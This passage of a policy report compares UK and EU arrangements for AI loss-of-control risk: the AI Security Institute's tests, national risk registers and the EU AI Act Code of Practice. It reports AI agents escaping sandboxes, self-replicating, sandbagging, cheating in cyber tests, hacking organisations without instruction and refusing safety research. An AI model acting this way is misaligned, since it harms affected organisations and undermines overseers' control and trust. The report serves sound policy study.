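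The institute's labels for its posts also show how it divides the work. A Chem-Bio group tests biological tools. A Control group works on monitoring agents, and in October 2025 it published ControlArena, a software library for such experiments. A Model Transparency group reported in May 2026 on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. The Red Team handles both misuse and misalignment. In February 2026 it published an automated method for defeating the best-defended models' safeguards, which is a misuse problem, and in April it published tests of whether models would sabotage research. The two jobs require overlapping skills because both involve designing situations in which a model might do something its developer did not want.

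The institute also did work under the new criminal misuse heading. In July 2025 it described plans to track AI-enabled crime, that December it set out its approach to AI-generated abuse imagery, and in 2026 it released a method for measuring how far models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This is reasonable evidence that the revised list influenced the institute's work. But Kyle announced the wording and the team on the same day, so the list may only have recorded a decision to start this work.

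The table classifies the institute's main tests of 2025 and 2026 by what they measured.

| Date | What the institute tested | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Whether agents can copy themselves to other machines | Capability |
| November 2025 | Whether three Claude models show signs of misalignment | Propensity |
| December 2025 | Two years of results on cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomy | Mostly capability |
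| March 2026 | Whether agents can break out of a restricted test environment | Capability |
| Spring 2026 | Cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Capability |
| April 2026 | When and why models act against users' intentions | Propensity |
| April 2026 | Whether models would sabotage AI safety research | Propensity |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills of Kimi K3, jointly with the US centre | Capability |
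| July 2026 | How models cheat in cyber capability tests | Propensity |
| September 2026 | How often GPT-6 Astra attacks software supply chains without permission in simulations | Propensity |

The even split overstates the share of propensity testing, because the table leaves out many smaller cyber capability studies that the institute published. Still, the contrast with the US centre is large, since no published American test had been designed to measure how often models cause harm without being asked to. The US centre also treated cheating by models mainly as a threat to the accuracy of scores, whereas the British Red Team, which found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, also considered what the behaviour would mean as models become more capable.

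Before the renaming, the institute's blog had no post devoted to a propensity test. Its early work on loss of control was mostly agent capability tests and plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The propensity tests began nine months after ministers dropped loss of control from their headline list. They probably began then because agents had become capable enough to make such tests worthwhile, and the new list did not prevent them.

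### A capability test and a propensity test

The AI Security Institute released its fullest public account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but had shared most results only with government and AI companies. Some of the findings concern misuse. For example, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

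The institute's self-replication tests measure capabilities relevant to loss of control. Its benchmark, RepliBench, divides replication into four parts: getting resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Testers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, told agents to carry them out in controlled settings, and recorded how often the agents succeeded. The Trends Report puts the success rate on the institute's self-replication evaluations at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

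The 60% result comes from simplified environments, and an agent would have to complete a whole chain of steps to spread in the real world, so the result is not the rate at which a model could escape. If there were four independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). That figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an agent can try again. The test also does not measure whether an agent would try to copy itself without instructions, which the institute had not seen a model do.

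The Trends Report has a similar gap on sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its ability. The law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), summarised the report's finding that models can sometimes do this "when prompted". This shows a capability but leaves open how often models sandbag unprompted.

A month before the report, the institute had published a propensity test of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers placed each model in a simulated AI company as a coding assistant and gave it safety research to do. The model had chances to sabotage the work, for instance by quietly introducing errors, but nobody told it to. The testers varied the purpose of the research, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement by another model. They confirmed no cases of sabotage,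 but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, which their developer presumably did not intend.

Seeing no sabotage is reassuring only if there are enough trials. If a model sabotages a fraction *p* of its jobs, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the usual rule of thumb that *n* clean trials rule out rates above about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials would rule out sabotage in more than about 1% of jobs. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean trials, far more than they can inspect by hand.

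The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. In April 2026 the institute reported an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox. Despite the engineers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent might also work out that it is being watched, and a hundred thousand more trials in the same sandbox wouldn't solve that problem.

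Later propensity tests did find misbehaviour. In September 2026 the Red Team reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had particular reason to look for this behaviour because in July agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

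### Money for testing and for alignment

In October 2025, the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described the £240 million for the four later years as enough to "maintain current operations", although the yearly budget would fall by about 9% from 2025/26, before accounting for inflation. Even so, the institute had several times as much money as the US centre and could plan years ahead.

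In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) does not give a period for the money, but if spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year to a £60 million budget. The Treasury listed it under "AI Security", alongside £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find software vulnerabilities. It introduced the whole package as a way to keep the country safe from "hostile threats", but described the institute's share more neutrally, as funding for testing, research and technical standards.

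Neither announcement divides the institute's money between misuse and misalignment. The best available figure for alignment comes from the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Its early partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects, and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought total funding to £27 million.

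Part of the £27 million comes from companies whose models the institute tests, so the total can't be compared directly with the institute's annual budget. The companies have an interest in alignment methods that work, and their contributions give researchers more money than the government alone had offered. But this also makes part of the funding dependent on the firms whose products create the risk. An earlier programme for systemic AI safety, with grants of up to £200,000, had 20 recipients in April 2025.

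### Did the security label protect alignment work?

On a favourable reading, "security" gave ministers a reason to keep paying for work on misalignment when "safety" had become less popular. An AI agent that hacks a hospital without being told to is a threat to critical infrastructure whatever caused it, so a security institute can study it without changing its mandate. The timing is consistent with this reading. Four months after the renaming, the government's spending review gave the institute £240 million, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that its job included developing and testing ways to reduce risks as well as measuring capabilities. Alignment grants followed a month later.

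The case is weaker than the sequence suggests, because the institute already had staff who cared about loss of control. In August 2024, under the old name, it had planned safety cases "focusing on risks from loss of control and autonomy". Those staff might have continued under any name if their budget had been left alone. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the extra £120 million to concern over security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That concern was probably the main reason for the increase, though the new name may have made it easy to include the money in a security package.

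The critics said the label narrowed what counts as a risk, and they were right about bias. A group harmed by a biased benefits algorithm could have asked the 2023 institute to investigate, but the 2025 institute would have sent the group elsewhere in the department. The institute gave up its focus on bias and free speech, which were politically contentious, but continued to study other social effects. After the renaming, it researched whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and how much it raises workers' productivity.

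For misalignment, the evidence goes against the critics. The institute's tests became broader even as the wording of its risk list narrowed to misuse, and its budget barely changed until October 2026. The list evidently did not limit what the institute tested. The American centre had a similar list, but only the British one went on to publish propensity tests, so the lists can't explain the difference. Funding, stable support from ministers and the researchers already in post are more plausible explanations, though two cases are too few to show how much each contributed.

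Kyle's letter may still have mattered. American staff who wanted to test for misalignment had only the phrase "demonstrable risks" to rely on, while their British colleagues could cite a minister who had told Parliament that the models themselves might be dangerous. A misuse-only list may do more damage when nobody in authority has mentioned other risks.

### Who can act on the findings

The institute tests and advises but cannot order companies to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. It has tried to make that goodwill more reliable through agreements, including a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, but neither gives it the powers of a regulator.

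The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the consequences in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, identifies ten gaps in British AI safety arrangements, including the lack of any power to compel access to models, require incident reports or halt deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's safety assessment differs from a company's. If the institute found before release that a billing agent broke into a system in one of every hundred jobs, it could tell the developer and ministers but could not delay the release. Most developers of the leading models are also based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction.

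The committee suggested criminalising the misuse of models for harm, which would not address an agent that causes harm without anyone instructing it to. It also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover both misuse and accidents because it would not depend on finding a culprit. This duty would also give a regulator a reason to use the institute's propensity results.

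For now, the government is approaching the problem through cyber law. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime to cover "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The bill sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, so it may better prepare a hospital for a rogue agent without requiring the developer to fix the agent. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. This is a step towards emergency planning, but it does not yet make either of them the risk owner.

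Advice can have considerable influence even without legal powers. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

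He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists control first, meaning that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Keeping AI away from "bad actors" comes in the fourth principle. This order nearly reverses the priorities announced in Munich 21 months earlier.

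The change may be an example of feedback between testing and lists that raises the priority of accidents instead of pushing them out. Because the institute had kept studying misalignment, it was able to tell the prime minister about it, and he put it at the top of the next list. Burnham said that conversations with AI companies and other leaders had also contributed, and the incidents of 2026 had already made the subject hard to avoid. His new committee can propose laws and assign duties to departments, powers the institute lacks.

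## The UK's national risk registers

Britain already has a procedure for assigning emergencies to departments, which starts with the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified assessment of the most serious acute risks to the country over the next two to five years. Each risk has a *lead government department*, which must arrange planning, response and recovery, as the Cabinet Office minister James Frith told MPs in *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The lead is meant to be the department with the most relevant expertise and powers. This procedure comes closer to creating a risk owner than anything in the American documents, except the duties that Biden's memorandum gave national security agencies over their own AI systems.

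The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified assessment. The government writes it for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The current edition contains 95 risks but omits some highly sensitive subjects.

For every risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) gives a future pandemic as an example. The scenario assumes that an unknown pathogen causes symptoms in up to half the population. Its likelihood is put at 5–25%, and it has the highest impact score. A hospital manager can use the scenario to estimate how many beds the hospital would need and how many staff would be off sick.

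The register also sorts risks by intent. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website describes accidents and natural hazards as non-malicious risks, and threats from people who want to do harm as malicious ones. The ordered and hijacked break-ins at the hospital would be malicious, while the break-in nobody ordered would be non-malicious. For most dangers, then, the register lists accidents separately from malicious acts, so an accident can have its own entry, scenario and lead department.

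The choice of category can also change a risk's score. Officials estimate the chance of a malicious event over two years, because such threats change quickly, and the chance of a non-malicious event over five. Suppose a nationally serious break-in by an AI agent has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance is about 4% over two years (1 − 0.98²), which scores 3 for likelihood, and about 10% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵), which scores 4. If officials treated a break-in that nobody told the agent to carry out as a malicious cyber attack, they would use the two-year period and could score it 3 instead of 4.

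### AI in the 2023 and 2025 registers

The UK government wrote in the foreword to the 2023 edition that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities but "also a number of risks". By the 2025 edition, it was describing AI as a *chronic risk*, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. An *acute risk* is a distinct event that calls for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

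Chronic risks have a marginal place in both the 2023 and 2025 editions of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, which cover them at the end of the methodology chapter. In the 2025 edition, the summaries of individual acute risks start nine pages later, in a separate chapter.

On 8 July 2025 the UK government published a separate document for chronic risks, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). It covers 26 risks in seven themes. AI comes under "Technology and cyber security", alongside changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

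The AI entry in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* is about four pages long and focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It defines the challenge as including "outpacing safety measures, misuse, and potential disruptions to society and the economy". The table sorts the entry's dangers using this report's terms.

| Type of danger | What the entry names |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, organised crime, child sexual abuse material, tampering with training data, design of bioweapons |
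| Accident | Biased or harmful outputs that lead to unfair decisions |
| Effects of wide adoption | Lost jobs, lower tax income, inequality, energy use, concentration of market power |
| Unclear | Progress "outpacing safety measures", privacy and copyright concerns |
| Loss of control | Not named |

The entry therefore covers both accidents and misuse, but gives far more space to misuse. The only accident it describes clearly is biased or harmful output. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems without being told to could be an example of AI "outpacing safety measures", but the government doesn't explain what might happen if AI did outpace them.

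The drafters had material on misalignment. The entry cites a 2023 paper by the Government Office for Science on the future risks of frontier AI, but only as evidence of what AI systems can do. It also lists the AI Security Institute as an example mitigation, and by then the institute had published a research agenda that included control and alignment. Less than two years earlier, the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit had given loss of control its own heading.

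The omission matters most in the diagram that connects AI to other risks. It shows two acute risks that AI could worsen, and both are deliberate attacks, one cyber and one with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the document, a worked example for planners on combining chronic risks into a scenario concerns ransomware designed with AI. The government calls these connections examples and doesn't suggest an accident, though a planner could add one.

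The analysis also gives AI no likelihood or impact score. The government thought that probability-based scores work less well for lasting problems, so it used workshops and future scenarios instead. The AI entry names no lead department, and the mitigations it lists are examples that "may not represent current government policy".

### What a departmental register can do

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 25 February without saying yes or no. He wrote that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, and noted that the 2025 edition already treated AI as a chronic risk. He also disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register,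 which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" and included loss-of-control scenarios.

So at least one department had considered the danger in enough detail to write scenarios. The answer does not cover how severe the scenarios were, how likely officials thought they were, or who would act if one happened.

Another question from the same day asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that models might behave "in unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously. Without a shared definition, departments could disagree about whether the hospital break-in was the kind of event the scenarios describe.

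Senior officials in the science department, chaired by its top civil servant, received regular reports on national risks related to the department's work, and an audit and risk committee then examined the risks, as Kanishka Narayan explained in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The department probably handled the AI register in much the same way. Officials who saw a worrying scenario in the register could commission research, ask the institute for tests or request more money.

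The science department could not use its own register to give another department a duty. An entry in the national register assigns a risk to a lead department, which is responsible for response and recovery, and the public version gives hospitals, councils and companies a common scenario to prepare for. Hospitals could not plan for a scenario in the science department's register unless the department chose to share it. Parliament would also find it hard to judge how well the department had prepared for an unpublished scenario.

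A departmental register also depends on its department continuing to exist. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that kept the AI risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but did not mention the register. The register may well have moved with AI strategy, since the same officials would need it.

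Seven weeks later, the government still had not finished dividing up the department. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted a "small number of policy areas" had not been reassigned and some staff didn't know where they would work. AI growth and infrastructure had gone to the business department, and cyber security to the department responsible for culture, media and sport. An AI taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance was to direct the overall strategy.

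If an AI agent hacked many hospitals without being told to, at least four departments would now have reason to get involved. The Cabinet Office has the specialists who study such agents, the culture department handles cyber policy, the business department deals with the AI industry, and the health department is responsible for the hospitals. The lead department model exists to settle in advance which of them is in charge.

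### The seven new risks of July 2026

The government published the 2026 register on 14 July, eight days before it announced the breakup of the science department. The new register added seven risks. Three are mainly deliberate: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, and interference in democracy. Three are unintended: disruption to data infrastructure, accidental damage to the gas transmission network, and "digital resilience failure", a widespread breakdown of computer systems. The seventh, significant disruption to the criminal justice system, could be deliberate or unintended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also mentions a new scenario for a cyber attack on police systems.

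The register has one entry for an attack on data infrastructure and another for disruption without an attack, so its drafters didn't favour attackers over accidents in general. But they didn't separate AI risks in this way. The guide's example of how AI affects the register is again misuse. It says AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and let less skilled people carry them out. Defence Online (2026) similarly summarised the update, describing AI as accelerating cyber attacks.

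Loss of control is not among the seven new risks or those the guide calls most significant, and the guide still uses AI as an example of a chronic risk. This strongly suggests that loss of control has no acute entry and therefore no lead department. However, the guide doesn't list all 95 risks or their lead departments, and the classified assessment could contain a scenario the government has chosen not to publish.

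Digital resilience failure is the new entry closest to misalignment. It would help a hospital prepare to work without its computers, whatever the cause. But the government based it on the global IT outage of July 2024, when systems stayed down until engineers repaired them. An AI agent, by contrast, might keep acting while engineers tried to stop it, or copy records without causing an outage.

The history of the IT outage entry supports the view that past events shape the lists. The outage happened in July 2024, and the entry appeared two years later. The guide also links the new entry on water to reported cyber attacks on the water sector. AI agents' unintended actions became widely known only over the summer of 2026. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases in which agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators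 intended". A register published in mid-July could have included little of this. If AI accidents took as long as the IT outage to get an entry, one would appear in about 2028.

### Should loss of control be an acute risk?

The government argues that AI is a chronic risk because its effects are widespread, continuous and likely to make many separate emergencies worse. It compares AI with climate change, which makes severe weather more likely, and with resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, which makes outbreaks of infectious disease more dangerous. Each time the assessment is updated, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks interact with their own. The department that plans for power cuts should therefore consider what AI might do to the grid, and the one that plans for disease should consider how AI might aid the development of bioweapons. If AI were listed as a single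 acute risk instead, both departments might leave it to someone else.

This works well for misuse, because cyber attacks and biological attacks already have acute entries. If AI makes either kind of attack more likely, the lead department for that attack can raise the score, change the scenario and revise the plan. Climate change works the same way. It is a chronic risk, but heatwaves and floods are acute risks, so a department has to plan for each.

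Loss of control appears to have no such counterpart. Only acute risks get a scenario, a lead department and a response plan, and a chronic risk gets these indirectly, through the acute risks it worsens. A department with no plan for a runaway AI agent also has little to rehearse. When the hospital's managers ask what to do about an agent that nobody can stop, the department that plans for cyber attacks may tell them how to keep a criminal out. But nobody would have had a duty to decide in advance who contacts the AI developer or who can demand that it shut the model down.

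One defence of the omission is that nobody can estimate the chance of such an event. The House of Lords Library described high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents, which makes policy difficult. Without a credible likelihood, officials would largely be guessing where to place the risk on the matrix. Yet the government gives a likelihood for a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified. Officials can look back at past pandemics, though, whereas the record of AI agents acting without instruction is very short. That record is probably good enough to estimate the likelihood of a scenario in which an agent breaks into several organisations and its operator takes days to stop it. It would be much less useful for a permanent loss of control, which officials might exclude anyway as a highly unlikely extreme.

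Listing a risk as acute would not guarantee good preparation for it. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) examined a risk already on the register and found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors planned to respond, and that exercises to test the plans had been limited. The auditors hoped that the science department, which had taken over coordination, would close these gaps, but the government abolished the department four months after the audit came out. The UK government also admitted in its July 2025 resilience action plan that it had been less prepared for COVID-19 than it should have been.

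Some kinds of preparation do not need a specific entry in the register. The government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's systems, patients would need the same help as after a flood or an ordinary software failure. However, general planning does not provide a way to deal with the agent itself.

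In July 2026 the Government Office for Science also published five AI scenarios outside the register. Aldane, in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, described them as a way of exploring plausible futures. A minister can use them to check whether a policy on jobs or education would still make sense if AI advanced faster than expected. Emergency planners need a worst-case scenario instead, because they have to know how many hospitals might be affected and for how long.

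In October 2026 the government started to plan for AI agents more directly, without waiting for a new edition of the register. Besides work on how to respond by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, it promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments usually deal with. Such an incident fits the government's definition of an acute risk much better than its definition of a chronic one.

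The October work shows that a missing heading doesn't prevent planning, but its timing gives some support to the objection. If there had been an acute entry, a lead department would have been responsible for a response plan before the summer's incidents. Instead, the government was still working out how to respond after them. A plan drafted in 2025 might have been poor, but officials could have tested and corrected it.

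The government could add an acute scenario for loss of control and still treat AI as a chronic risk. The register already includes linked scenarios, such as those for flooding from the sea, rivers and surface water. Officials could add a version of digital resilience failure in which AI agents cause the damage without being told to and resist attempts to stop them. A separate entry would be clearer, because some of the harm, such as stolen records, would involve no outage.

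The Cabinet Office would be the obvious lead department. It has the AI Security Institute, runs the national crisis response system and already leads the overall response to severe weather. But it also oversees the whole resilience system, so it would be helping to check its own preparations. It could reduce that problem by relying on the outside experts who already review risks, or on the Government Office for Science, which has a team that challenges the assessments.

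## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

An official European Union (EU) list of AI risks gives loss of control its own heading. Under the AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can fine companies that fail to deal with this risk. Britain's science department wrote its own loss-of-control scenarios and kept them in an unpublished register. In the EU, the developers of the most capable models write the scenarios, and the AI Office can demand information about them.

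### From a recital to four named risks

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. The Act defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that companies build on a model. The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. The experts who drafted the detailed rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

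Since August 2025 these companies have had to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The definition of systemic risk does not depend on intent, so these duties cover both accidents and misuse. The Act distinguishes the two in recital 110, which lists intentional misuse and unintended issues of control in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create a duty by itself.

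The recital does not specify which tests a company should run. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the recital into a procedure. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four "specified" risks and any other systemic risks they identify.

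| Specified risk | What it covers | Accident or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Models that enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials | Mostly misuse, but accidents are named |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | Mostly accident |
| Cyber offence | Models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Misuse, judging by the examples |
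| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large groups or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Mostly misuse, though a model could do it unasked |

The list separates loss of control from misuse, although its first heading combines accidents with misuse. The explanation of the cyber heading is about AI making attacks easier for malicious actors, so an agent that breaks into a hospital's network without being told to fits better under loss of control.

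Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They name misalignment as one possible source, along with self-replication, deception and power-seeking. Because the definition does not depend on the cause, it also covers a system that somebody deliberately built to escape oversight.

The loss of control also need not be permanent. Stix and colleagues point out that this is a lower bar than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio helped to lead both documents. The Code's definition could cover a case where the billing company loses control of its agent on Monday and regains it on Tuesday. One such break-in would hardly affect the whole EU market, but the developer would have to consider what happens if thousands of customers use a model with the same tendency.

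### What a developer has to do

For loss of control, a company that has signed the Code works through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
2. It writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model.
3. It gathers outside evidence, such as records of past incidents, and evaluates the model.
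4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It compares the result with risk tiers it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
6. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
7. It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why it judged the risk acceptable.

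The company must then monitor the model after release and update the report if the justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it usually has to send an update at least every six months. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already proved safe or the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

The Code requires signatories to assign what it calls "systemic risk ownership". A signatory can do this by giving the responsibility to the executives who run activities such as research or product development. A different executive, with no responsibility for those activities, must then support and monitor the company's risk management. An American developer that follows only the voluntary guidance of October 2026 can choose whether to appoint an equivalent person.

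Samwald and colleagues chose the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. In making this choice, they clearly had risks without an attacker in mind. A company following the Code can start from a model's behaviour without first inventing an adversary.

The Code also lists ten propensities that can lead to systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. Another, "lawlessness", covers acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of others, which describes the billing agent at the hospital's login page fairly well.

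The Code's testing rules do not clearly require companies to test a model's propensities. Evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are the tools and access the model has. A company could argue that "and/or" lets it measure capabilities alone. The AI Office would have a good reply, because the Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and methods appropriate to each risk. A company probably cannot assess misalignment appropriately without checking what its model does unasked.

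The rules on risk tiers favor capabilities more strongly. For each of the four specified risks, companies must define the tiers by capabilities and *may* add propensities. A company that used only capabilities would put agent A, the more skilled of the two invented agents from the earlier comparison, in a higher tier than agent B. Yet B would cause over 300 times as many accidental break-ins, because it attempts them unasked far more often.

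One argument for starting with capabilities is that testers can measure them more reliably. The Code of Practice also requires testers to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must push the model at least as hard as the relevant misusers could, and match the conditions in which customers are expected to use it. This last requirement would suit a realistic test of the billing agent, with an ordinary invoicing job and a weak login page.

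### What the AI Office can demand

The companies' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require measures to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

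The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable power. But these measures mainly concern a model's availability to customers. If a model had already copied itself to machines outside the company's control, a recall would not retrieve the copies.

Companies can release a model without the Office's approval. They must deliver the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can let a company acting in good faith send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In practice, the developer first decides whether the risk of loss of control is acceptable, and the Office checks that decision afterwards.

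The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. It had held these talks since 2025 and expected to intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers where talks were not enough. This approach may quickly get useful information from a cooperative company, but it leaves the public with little evidence of what the Commission's AI Office asked for or what the company changed.

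Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with loss of control. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it. The company has to show in some other way that it meets its obligations, and it could dispute details that signatories have accepted.

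The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as employment or essential services) until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, from 2 December 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, noted that the delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

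The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to cover at most half that many companies, so some of the recipients presumably have only the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

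In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In this case, a regulator used its legal powers to investigate a possible loss of control.

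### When a model copies its own weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Samwald and colleagues name self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, but the Code's incident categories don't include loss of control. A model that copies out its own weights comes under "serious cybersecurity breach", which also covers theft of the weights by an outsider and cyberattacks in general.

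The glossary combines the two causes in a single term, "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which means that the model itself or an unauthorised actor has accessed or transferred the weights. The definition of "insider threats" is broader, covering disgruntled employees, industrial spies, models that copy themselves and accidental leaks. The Code thus separates accidents from misuse when a company assesses risks in advance, but partly combines them after an incident.

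The combination has practical advantages. A thief and a misaligned model might both send the weights out over the same network, and the same alarm could catch either. The category also has a short deadline, since developers must make a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. They have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A separate heading for loss of control might not have led to a faster response.

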